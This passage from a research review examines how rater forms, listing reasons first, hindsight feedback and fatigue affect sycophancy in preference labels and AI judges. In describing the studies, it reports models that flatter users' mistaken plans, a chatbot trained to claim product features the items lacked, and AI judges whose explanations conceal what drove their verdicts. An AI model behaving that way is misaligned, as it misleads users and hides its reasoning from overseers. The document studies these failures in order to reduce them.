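For example, suppose 20% of a model's responses praise the card debt plan and the other 80% warn against it. If 55% of raters prefer praise whenever the two are compared, the Bradley-Terry formula scores praise higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of praise by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22.

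| Training pressure (β) | Praise rate if 55% of raters prefer praise | Praise rate if 45% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |

A ten-point shift in the labels makes the difference between flattery spreading and nearly disappearing. If having raters list considerations first could produce that shift, it would affect flattery far more than the number suggests.

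Lopsided comparisons also count for more than close ones, because the reward gap reflects the average log-odds across pairs. If praise gets 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.11, and light training makes praise rarer even though most raters preferred it in nine of the pairs. So a form that made the debt impossible to miss in a few comparisons could reduce praise more than one that shifted every comparison slightly.

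Shapira and colleagues measured how common the tilt is by generating 128 responses to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, with half the responses endorsing the mistake and half correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsing half a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new responses, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. To remedy this, they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, which is similar to the negative rubric weights that Gaebler's team tried.

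Preference labels are not the only source of flattery and may not be the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models that had only learned to continue text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did.

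Better labels can't stop a model from picking up flattery before it sees any labels, but they could remove some of it afterwards. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly opposed sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, but they saw no sign that this happened.

### Three raters with the same form

Suppose three raters, Ruth, Omar and Helen, each fill in a pros-and-cons form for the card debt responses. All three would have chosen Response A without the form.

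Ruth can't think of a fault to enter for Response A, so she goes back to the user's message. She notices the 22%, does the sum and chooses B. She changed her label because filling in the form led her to make a check she would have skipped.

Omar lists "supportive tone" and "encourages saving" for A, and "could say more" against it. For B he lists "gives figures" and "discouraging". Everything on his list is true, but he never does the sum, and he chooses A. An auditor who compares his list with his label will find that they match. If writing reasons has the same effect here as it did with the posters, it may even lead him to give tone more weight.

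Like the user, Helen believes that nobody should put off investing. She writes "sound advice" for A and "ignores the value of starting early" against B. She prefers A because she thinks it is correct, not because it flatters the user. Shapira and colleagues name raters sharing the user's mistake as one way labels can come to favour agreement. More boxes would only give Helen room for more reasons to prefer A.

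Asking "How much would the user gain or lose in a year by following each response?" would affect all three. Omar would have to decide openly that kindness is worth $800, and Helen would at least see a figure that counts against her view. But the developer has to know what to ask. A more general question could ask raters to state the user's main assumption and support or refute it with a calculation or a source.

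Suppose, using invented numbers, that 55 of 100 raters choose A without a form, and 25 of those 55 would switch if they did the sum. A's share falls to 45% if open boxes prompt ten of the 25 to do it, as in the right-hand column of the table above, and to 30% if the direct question prompts all 25. Neither version changes the choice of the other 30 raters, who would choose A even after doing the sum.

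Asking raters for a verdict on accuracy is a weaker safeguard against flattery than asking them for a calculation. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes a test in which raters marked separate types of error in responses, some of which answered a different prompt. Being off-topic shouldn't make a text less fluent, but raters had trouble separating qualities like fluency from their overall opinion. The researchers suspect that first impressions influenced each judgment. Omar might well tick "accurate" for A because he likes it.

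### What happens when people check

None of the studies reviewed here measures whether listing considerations first makes raters less likely to reward sycophancy, or whether extra time alone does. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), notes more broadly that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive it. The available evidence concerns related changes, such as making people check facts.

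In Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), *Fool Me, Fool Me*, people on Mechanical Turk chose between a ChatGPT response that admitted ignorance about a recent event and one that confidently gave false information. They preferred the false response 69.6% of the time, even though the instructions said that one of the two was false. A separate group also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen response was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. That group preferred the false response at nearly the same rate, 68.25%.

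The check had more effect in another pair of experiments, where people chose between an ordinary response and the same response with its true and false statements marked. Preference for the unmarked version was 60.1% without the check and 51% with it. However, the marks showed people the answer to the check, so they may have chosen the marked version to avoid the wait.

In both cases the check came after each choice, so it could only influence later ones. The experiments also asked people which response they preferred, not which was better under a developer's instructions. Still, the results are a reason to worry about raters like Omar, because people who know an answer is false may not reject it. A form that helps raters notice errors therefore also needs instructions on how much errors matter.

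Helen's problem is different, because she lacks the right information. Sharma and colleagues studied raters in her position by showing crowdworkers pairs of responses to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. One response agreed persuasively and the other explained the mistake. The workers couldn't use the internet or other fact-checking tools. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. Listing considerations first might not have helped them, because they would have drawn the list from the same limited knowledge.

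Outside evidence can help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims more accurately when they could read either retrieved passages or an AI model's explanation. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. A link to a reliable page on credit card interest would probably help Helen more than another empty box.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that raters with sources preferred fewer, more varied citations, so such raters don't necessarily favor an answer just because it looks reliable.

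### Showing raters the consequences

A developer could also show raters how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this hindsight feedback with chatbots that advised shoppers. The shopper needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but could learn what each product offered only by asking the chatbot.

The researchers trained one chatbot on judgments made right after the conversation. For the other, an AI model first simulated what the shopper would buy and whether the purchase met the shopper's need, and the judge saw that outcome before comparing the conversations. AI models played the shoppers and the judge during training. Two hundred people were then randomly assigned to try one of the finished chatbots.

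| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the two chatbots about the same, even though one had learned to claim features that the products lacked. After learning the outcome, they rated that chatbot more than a point lower. This is the clearest evidence here that people change their ratings of pleasing but bad advice when they get the missing information.

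The change was smaller on a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The model scored 68.5% before this training, 70.0% after immediate feedback and 66.7% after hindsight feedback. It had trained only on shopping, so a large effect would have been surprising.

Listing asks raters to foresee consequences, and Response A's assurances that the plan is sound can distort what they foresee. A simulated outcome doesn't depend on those assurances. Omar and Helen would learn from a note that the user ended the year $800 worse off, even if neither thought to calculate it. But the simulation has to be accurate, and interest payments are easier to simulate accurately than a grieving friend's reaction to a message.

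### Naming the problem in the instructions

Some developers already name the problem in their guidelines. Besides their rule about false premises, Wang and colleagues tell raters to search the internet when unsure of a fact and to prefer responses that express uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. They don't report how much these rules changed the labels.

Wording affects which responses AI judges prefer. When Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, with the user asking for truthful answers, the reward model selected fewer sycophantic responses than it did without the exchange.

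The wording of the considerations can also do damage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading criteria for appealing values, and the criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". They then trained a small model on criteria that either emphasized or suppressed each of 20 such values. The model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average when the criteria emphasized a value, compared with 36.9% when they suppressed it. The researchers had picked values likely to show this effect, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. Human raters may respond differently, but labelling a box "supportive" plainly encourages answers like Omar's.

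An instruction to watch for flattery can also lead raters to penalise correct agreement. Suppose the user had planned to pay off the card before investing and asked for approval. The right response is to agree, but a rater looking for sycophancy might prefer one that invents an objection. A test of whether a form reduces flattery therefore needs pairs where the user is right as well as pairs where the user is wrong. Otherwise, raters who simply penalise agreement would appear to have improved.

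### Judging a reply to your own question

Ruth, Omar and Helen are judging a reply to a stranger. In some projects, raters judge replies to their own messages, and someone who has just asked for approval of a plan has more reason to reward a reply that gives it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that labels from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters, partly because the writer always shares the belief expressed in the prompt.

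The data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues only partly fit the conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, while Anthropic's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the preference for agreeable responses rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. This pattern would be expected if people with a real problem want reassurance most when the stakes are high. Across all claims, however, the preference was larger in Anthropic's data, and the two datasets also differ in their prompts and models.

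Users may be influenced by an AI's reply even when they are on guard. The Decoder reports that in a study by Cheng's team in *Science*, replies still influenced people's judgments when they knew the replies came from an AI.

Listing considerations is probably also harder for the user than for an outsider, because the user already has reasons for the plan and may list only those. An outsider has no plan to defend and can check the interest just as easily. But only the user knows whether Response B came across as helpful or as a lecture, so a developer might ask outsiders about the facts and users about the tone.

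## Whether written reasons guide the choice or justify it afterwards

In the card debt example, Omar's list matched his label. His completed form would look the same whether he weighed his points and found that they favoured Response A, or picked A within seconds and then wrote down whatever supported it.

If most raters pick first and write afterwards, listing considerations may add confidence, but their labels would be the same without it. Listing also wouldn't cause the harm seen in the poster study, since a list that only justifies a choice can't change it. But the developer would have paid for lists that didn't improve the labels, and anyone who audited the lists or trained a model on them would be using raters' defenses of their choices as if they showed how the raters decided.

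### Explaining choices people never made

The suspicion that people invent their reasons goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study. Wu notes that shoppers in the study chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. However, Newell and Shanks argued that the shoppers may have explained their choices honestly.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they preferred, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking why. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In other cases they gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

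Later experiments altered the answers people had given to moral and political questions. People noticed between a third and a half of these changes, more than in the earlier experiments. False feedback can also affect later choices, since people who accepted a swapped face as their own choice went on to prefer it.

### Swapping AI responses

Wu used the same method to test preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better response in each pair. On half of the trials, a second page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For four of the 20 pairs, this page showed the response the participant had rejected.

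Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. AI models then sorted the justifications by which response they described, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

| What the justification contained | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| A remark that this was not the chosen response | 18 (9%) |
| Details from the response the participant had chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
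| Details from the response the participant had rejected | 42 (21%) |
| Only general praise | 71 (35.5%) |

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose a response that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this other response for "specific and accurate information".

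When participants missed a swap and gave a specific justification, it fitted their original choice 62% of the time. In those cases, they apparently remembered something about why they had chosen, even while looking at the wrong text. The table therefore doesn't support the strongest version of the theory, in which people make up reasons for whatever is in front of them.

The 91% may also overstate how often people missed the swaps. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have had little preference to remember, since participants agreed with the published labels on only 56.1% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

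The experiment also left the labels intact. Participants chose before the swap, so a real project would have stored their actual choices. But the study discredits written justifications as evidence of how someone chose, which matters for the many projects that ask for reasons after the label. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2026 study of how people judge whether one statement follows from another, still had annotators pick a label, then explain it, then rate their confidence.

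The study doesn't test listing considerations first, because the reasons came after the choice. A rater who has to write before choosing has no official choice to defend, though they may have a private favourite. Wu suggests having people state explicit criteria before they commit as one possible remedy, but did not try it.

### Changes that accuracy doesn't reveal

A developer could test whether listing first produces a better reward model without knowing whether the written reasons guide the choice, but Wu's label-corruption experiment suggests that an improvement would be hard to see. Flipping 16% to 33% of the labels halved the average score gap, yet the small model's accuracy on fresh pairs fell by only 2.5 percentage points with 20% flipped and 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

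The damage was easier to see when Wu used the reward models to select responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, and Wu selected the one each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. Their scores fell as corruption rose, and with half the labels flipped they were no better than those of randomly chosen responses.

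Wu also points out that every corrupted model scored its own picks higher when it had more responses to choose from, which creates an illusion of progress. This finding is less informative than it sounds, because the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of four even if the scores are random.

A form that changed one label in ten, for better or worse, would therefore hardly change the reward model's measured accuracy. Wu tested all the models on the same unaltered labels, which a developer usually can't do because test labels normally come from the same raters and the same form as the training labels. If the form pushed everyone towards longer responses, the reward model could learn that pattern and appear more accurate because the test labels share it.

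The 16% to 33% are labels that Wu flipped on purpose, and the 91% from the swapping experiment is the share of swaps that went unnoticed, so neither figure measures how many real labels are wrong.

### How to catch a list written to suit

The simplest way to test the effect of listing first is to record a quick choice, collect the list, and then ask for the final label. If hardly anyone changes their answer, the list probably did little, although some raters may keep their first choice just to look consistent. Recording that choice could therefore cause the rationalization that the test is meant to detect. Some changes will also be ordinary inconsistency, like the 32% of answers that changed over three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. So the developer needs a comparison group that makes a quick choice, spends the same time rereading, and chooses again without writing anything.

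Randomly assigning half the raters to list reasons before choosing and the other half to list them afterwards avoids the early commitment. Everyone writes reasons, so any systematic difference in the labels comes from the order. If the labels are similar, the lists may have had no effect, or raters who chose first may have thought of their reasons before choosing because they knew a list was coming.

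A developer could also check whether the list predicts the final label better than the first impression does. Suppose 100 raters quickly pick Response A in the card debt case. Other people read their lists without seeing any label and judge that 40 favour Response B. If 30 of those 40 raters then choose B, compared with three of the other 60, the lists contain information about the final label that the quick choices didn't. If only four of the 40 choose B, the lists have little to do with the final labels.

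Even the first result wouldn't prove that writing changed anyone's mind. A rater might notice the 22% while rereading, switch to B, and then write a list to match. To rule this out, the developer could require a randomly chosen half of the raters to state what each plan would cost over a year. If those raters choose B more often, the required item must be the cause.

These tests show whether listing considerations first changes the labels, but finding out whether it improves them requires pairs with a trusted answer. No published study appears to have run any of these tests on human preference labels.

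### Reasons before verdicts in court

The closest human test comes from law. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, randomized the order of reasons and verdict among Chinese judges at a training course. The judges read about a poor man who hit and injured someone with his motorcycle while rushing his wife, who was in labour, to hospital. The law required him to pay full compensation, which was more than he could easily afford. Some judges gave a verdict and then explained it on the next page. Others had to finish writing their reasons before they could reach the verdict page.

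| | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded full compensation | 14 of 44 (32%) | 24 of 37 (65%) |
| Average award (yuan) | 138,402 | 183,490 |
| Average confidence in the decision | 69% | 56% |

If judges had decided immediately and then written reasons to match, the order should have made no difference. The groups were small, so the true gap in full awards could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percentage points, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

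Liu thinks the judges who decided first were more confident because they had persuaded themselves that their verdicts were right. This fits the idea that writing reasons after a decision adds confidence without adding information. But people became slightly less confident after justifying an estimate of how poisonous an imaginary bug was.

Whether the judges who wrote their reasons first decided better depends on the standard. They followed the law more closely, and a developer with written instructions would want raters to do the same with those instructions. But a judge can cite a statute for full compensation and has much less to cite for mercy, so writing reasons first may have led judges to choose the side that was easier to argue for. In the case of the grieving friend, the same effect would lead raters to prefer the guide with six sample phrases.

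A second experiment tested whether writing reasons makes judges less influenced by an irrelevant detail. The 145 judges read about a woman who had chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, after which one of them died. Some judges also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken earlier that day, which had no bearing on whether she had acted in self-defence. Judges who decided without writing reasons first gave harsher sentences when they knew about the bribe. Those who wrote reasons first were significantly less affected.

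Judges who only had to wait a minute before deciding did about as well as those who wrote, so writing may have helped mainly by delaying the verdict. With six groups of roughly 24 judges each, the study was too small to detect a modest difference between writing and waiting.

The published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), adds an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of their reasons, as some judges leave opinions to their clerks, and this reinforced their biases. The same may happen to raters who choose a response and have a chatbot fill in the form.

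Reasons written after a verdict can look sound while leaving out what influenced it, even when experts write them. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant changed the rate at which judges upheld the original ruling by 45%, while a precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned those facts. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges could also use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased decision.

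### Changing the order for AI judges

With an AI judge, a developer can test the effect of putting the explanation before or after the verdict by editing one line of the prompt. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have caused it. An explanation written before the verdict might have caused it, but the model might also have reached the same verdict without it.

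Neither asking for reasons first nor asking for the score first has consistently worked better so far. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used an AI judge to score texts from zero to two. The researchers had copied a prompt that asked for an explanation and then a score, but they found that the scores agreed better with human annotations when the score came first. That order also let them stop the judge's output after about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) instead of 150.

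Reasoning did better in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where the judge chose between two responses. A small model scored 85.0 when it reasoned before choosing and 79.8 when it didn't. The answers counted as correct came from a larger model that also reasons, so some of the gain may come only from the two models being more alike. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also concludes that reasoning helps a judge choose between two responses.

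In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether AI judges kept their preference when two responses swapped positions. The 13 general-purpose models they tested reversed their preference about three times as often when the responses were close in quality. Having one model reason at greater length improved consistency only slightly.

They got a clearer benefit by having the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to all 15 pairs of responses. Contradictions between the two orders fell by 16.1%. A judge can't tailor one fixed list to the response it prefers in every pair. This method resembles asking a rater what a good answer should cover before showing any responses. The gain is in consistency, though, which a judge could achieve even with poor criteria.

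Asking for more explanation doesn't always improve choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most of them towards the option with the higher expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. The study did not separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it.

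### Locking the evidence

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a strict form of listing considerations first on five small open models. The judge first wrote notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting the text that supported each note. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change, and the scores decided the winner. The researchers compared this judge with one that gave a verdict followed by a short explanation, and with one whose prompt named the same four criteria.

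In most tests, one model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the right verdict was a tie. The researchers attached false labels about which kind of system had written each summary, recorded a verdict, and then revealed the true labels. In another test, they padded one summary with repetition.

| Range across the five models | Verdict, then explanation | Criteria in the prompt | Locked notes |
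|---|---|---|---|
| Called equivalent summaries a tie | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after the true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |

Locked notes did best on every measure, but part of the result in the second row follows from the study's design. A judge that may use only its old notes has little basis for changing its verdict, and it would ignore a useful correction as well as a misleading label. The study also had no group that judged again without new labels, so some of the other judges may have changed their verdicts because they were judging a second time.

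In the middle column, naming criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding than naming none, perhaps because padding can pass for completeness. Forms with fixed headings may carry the same risk. Tapwal and colleagues describe the version with named criteria as reasoning before the verdict, but the prompt they print asks for the verdict first and the explanation second. The result is therefore better evidence about suggesting criteria than about listing considerations first. The researchers report no margins of error.

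### What AI judges leave out of their reasons

Even a detailed explanation can omit what decided the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six AI judges pairs of texts with made-up labels, then swapped the labels and measured how the judges' choices changed. When one answer to a factual question was dated 1950 and the other 2025, swapping the dates changed the rate at which GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. For creative writing, swapping the labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the labels either.

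Two of the judges did mention the dates in about half of their explanations of factual answers, but their choices still moved by 32 and 37 points, so mentioning the dates evidently didn't remove their influence. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found similar hidden effects in GPT-4o and a Gemini model.

These judges gave their choice before their reason, so the studies have the same limit as Wu's experiment with people. But reasoning that comes first can be just as incomplete. Tapwal and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which models used hidden cues to reach an answer but left them out of the step-by-step reasoning before it.

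Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which they can't do with a human rater. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open models and found that a simple program reading this activity could often identify the better response when the model's verdict was wrong. The program scored 0.846, compared with 0.507 when the researchers shuffled the labels it learned from. Some of its score came from surface features such as length and position, but it still scored 0.686 after they removed these. A judge can therefore hold useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect.

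Wu also tested whether AI judges would defend choices they hadn't made. Fifteen models chose a response, and the next message congratulated them on choosing the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this false claim, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the first answer gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly worse at noticing the false claim.

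However, the record didn't make the models keep to their reasons. When the user correctly named the model's choice but called the other response much better, the typical model switched to that response 91.4% of the time.

### Reward models that write a critique first

Some developers now train reward models to write a critique before giving a verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that if training rewards only correct verdicts, two models with equally accurate verdicts earn the same reward, even if one gives unsound reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) warns that in subjective tasks the written reasoning often justifies a biased decision.

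*Judging the Justification* and *EnGRICH* (2026) both propose rewarding good reasons as well as correct verdicts. *Judging the Justification* scores each critique on whether it is sound, covers what matters and supports the verdict. *EnGRICH*, which trains on critiques written by people, lists one to five checkable points that a good comparison should address, and another model checks the trained model's critique against them. *EnGRICH* deletes the verdict from the critique before this check so that the checker can't approve a critique just because it ends with the right answer.

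Developers could do the same with human lists by hiding the label from the auditor. An auditor who knows that Omar chose Response A will probably find his list convincing, but one who sees only the list might notice that it never mentions interest.

### From AI judges to people

Comparing labels when reasons come before or after the choice is a cleaner test of whether reasons guide the choice for AI judges than for people. A model that chooses first can't use an explanation it hasn't written yet, unless it reasons in hidden text beforehand. A human rater who expects to explain a choice may think of the explanation before clicking, so the order may matter less for people.

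AI judges also differ from human raters in their training. Developers train many models to reason their way to correct answers, and Ge and colleagues found that models trained for mathematical reasoning were much less affected than others by requests to explain themselves. Human raters get no comparable training. Most of the judges in these experiments were also small or older models, so the results may not apply even to the best AI judges of late 2026.

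Locked notes would be the easiest of these methods to try with people. On an ordinary form, a rater can pick a response, then go back and rewrite the list to match. To prevent this, the developer could lock each consideration as the rater enters it and ask which response is better only after the list is finished. Raters would still know the question was coming, so the developer would also need to randomize the order to find out whether the lists had guided their choices.

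## What listing costs in time, effort and fatigue

Even a list that guides the rater's choice may not be worth the time it takes, because a developer could spend the same money on more labels. Raters who tire of filling in forms may also do both the lists and the labels badly.

### From two extra seconds to four times as long

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko timed two of the researchers and two paid students as they labelled film reviews positive or negative. The annotators gave only a label for some reviews, and for others also highlighted phrases that supported it.

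| | Seconds per review, label only | Time with phrases, as a multiple | Phrases per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 62 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Student 2 | 28 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Researcher 1 | 37 | 1.9 | 7 |
| Researcher 2 | 104 | 2.4 | 11 |

Zaidan and colleagues estimate that giving rationales as well as a label usually takes about twice as long as giving the label alone. The increase was larger for Student 2, who must have been skimming the roughly 700-word reviews when only a label was required. Some of this student's extra time probably went on reading that the others were already doing.

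The labels were 92–97% accurate in both versions of the task, which left little room for improvement. The extra time did produce useful training material. When the researchers trained a text classifier on one person's highlighted phrases as well as the labels, its accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Developers get this benefit only if they keep the lists and train on them.

These timings amount to about 5 to 13 extra seconds per phrase. Workers in the search-relevance experiment had to paste only one excerpt, which helps explain why experienced workers took 29 seconds with it and 27 without. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that Zaidan's annotators may also have been more thoughtful. The search workers earned a fixed fee per page, and the researchers expected them to pick a plausible passage from near the top. In a pilot, the team paid ten cents for the version with an excerpt and five for the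 version without, then equalized the pay when experienced workers' times converged.

Long AI responses resemble the film reviews more, because their good and bad points are scattered through several hundred words. A pros-and-cons form for two responses needs at least four entries, which raters also have to write themselves. At 40 words a minute, typing four ten-word entries takes a minute, not counting time to think. That would add two-thirds to a 90-second comparison, but only a tenth to a ten-minute comparison like WebGPT's.

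### How raters save effort

Raters paid a fixed fee per comparison have a reason to write as little as the form accepts. If it requires two points, most will probably stop at two. The two students in the film study had the same guidelines, yet one marked twice as many phrases as the other. In the search experiment, workers could enter a stock sentence if a page's text hadn't helped them decide, and they did so about 10% of the time. The researchers intended it for pages where pictures mattered, but some workers also used it for irrelevant pages. A rater comparing AI responses could similarly paste "clear and helpful" into every box.

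Raters who try to save effort can also end up giving different labels. Survey researchers have long known that people learn which answers bring follow-up questions and avoid giving them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also do this when checking an AI system's work.

In one study, 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures in ten tables from company reports. The researchers chose a value for each table and presented it as the output of an AI system. Participants marked each value correct or incorrect. A randomly chosen half also had to type in the right value whenever they marked one incorrect.

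The people with this extra work rejected fewer values, both wrong and right. On the seven tables that the researchers scored, their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the groups did not differ in a model that adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. The extra work therefore didn't reduce overall accuracy, but it shifted errors towards accepting wrong values. If more of the values had been wrong, this shift could have made people less accurate.

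Four of the seven scored values were wrong, so for accuracy to rise, the rate of false rejections must have fallen by more than the rate of false acceptances rose. Perhaps some people looked for a better value and found none. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect.

On a preference form, asking for reasons only after a "much better" answer would probably produce more "slightly better" answers, and waiving them for ties would probably produce more ties. Listing first avoids this problem if every comparison requires a list, because raters have already done the work when they choose a label. But an option to skip the pair or reject both responses would again let them avoid the work.

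### Long forms and long projects

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) studied the length of web surveys in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*. According to Revilla and Hoehne (2020), the study found that people skipped more of the questions near the end and gave shorter answers to open-ended ones. A free-text list is an open-ended question, so it may be the first part of a labelling form where answers get worse.

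The wider survey evidence on whether longer questionnaires reduce data quality is mixed. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, cites several studies that found larger measurement errors late in questionnaires, but considers the effect of length less certain for web surveys. *Surely Shorter is Better?* describes an Austrian experiment that compared 50-minute and 35-minute versions of a questionnaire. Response rates differed only slightly, and the other measures of quality apparently differed little.

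Labelling can go on for weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave steadily longer runs of the same label, which the researchers took as a sign of inattentive labelling.

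Fatigue is only one possible explanation. The students' average runs grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, but with this mix of labels, attentive students labelling tweets in random order would average about 1.6. Changes in speed also did not match changes in agreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off.

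The time between the students' labels predicted agreement much better. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The gaps widened as tests and deadlines approached, so university pressure may have affected both when the students labelled and how carefully. The students may also have been sitting together when they labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, so some of the early agreement could have come from talking.

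Data on a single shift of preference labelling are much weaker. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour among annotators who only chose between two responses, and by 0.03 an hour among those who used sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each response. The slider group also worked faster. These results would favour light forms of listing, but Du never defines the quality measure and each group had only five people.

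Tired raters would harm the labels more if they all erred in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may shift what raters reward, and that averaging won't remove a shift that many raters share. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data. They also focus more on distress than on tedious forms, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content.

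The arithmetic behind their worry is sound. Suppose 75% of fresh raters choose Response B in the card debt case, but only 45% of tired raters do because they are swayed by the praise. If half the labels come from tired raters, B gets 60% of the labels. If more than five-sixths come from tired raters, A gets the majority. Requiring a list might make a tired rater notice the debt, but writing lists all day might also have caused the fatigue.

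### One slow label or several quick ones

Suppose a quick label is right 70% of the time and a label made after listing considerations takes three times as long. For the same money, the developer could buy three quick labels and take the majority. If the raters' errors are independent, that majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so listing has to raise a single label's accuracy above 78.4% to be the better use of the money.

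If a label made after listing takes only twice as long as a quick one, it has to be more than 70% accurate to beat two quick labels. Two quick labels are no more accurate than one, because when the raters disagree the developer has to choose between them at random. In either case, the developer could instead spend the money on quick labels for new pairs, which would also give the reward model more prompts to learn from.

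Suppose one pair in five contains a flattering response that misleads most raters, so a quick label is right only 30% of the time on those pairs and 80% of the time on the rest. The average is still 70%, but extra votes help less because the raters share a bias.

| Quick labels per pair | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared bias on one pair in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
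| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80.0% |

With unlimited quick labels, the majority is right on every ordinary pair and wrong on every flattering one. If listing raised a label's accuracy on the flattering pairs from 30% to 80% and changed nothing else, a single listed label would be right 80% of the time. It would be as good as any number of quick labels, and worth buying at three or even five times the price.

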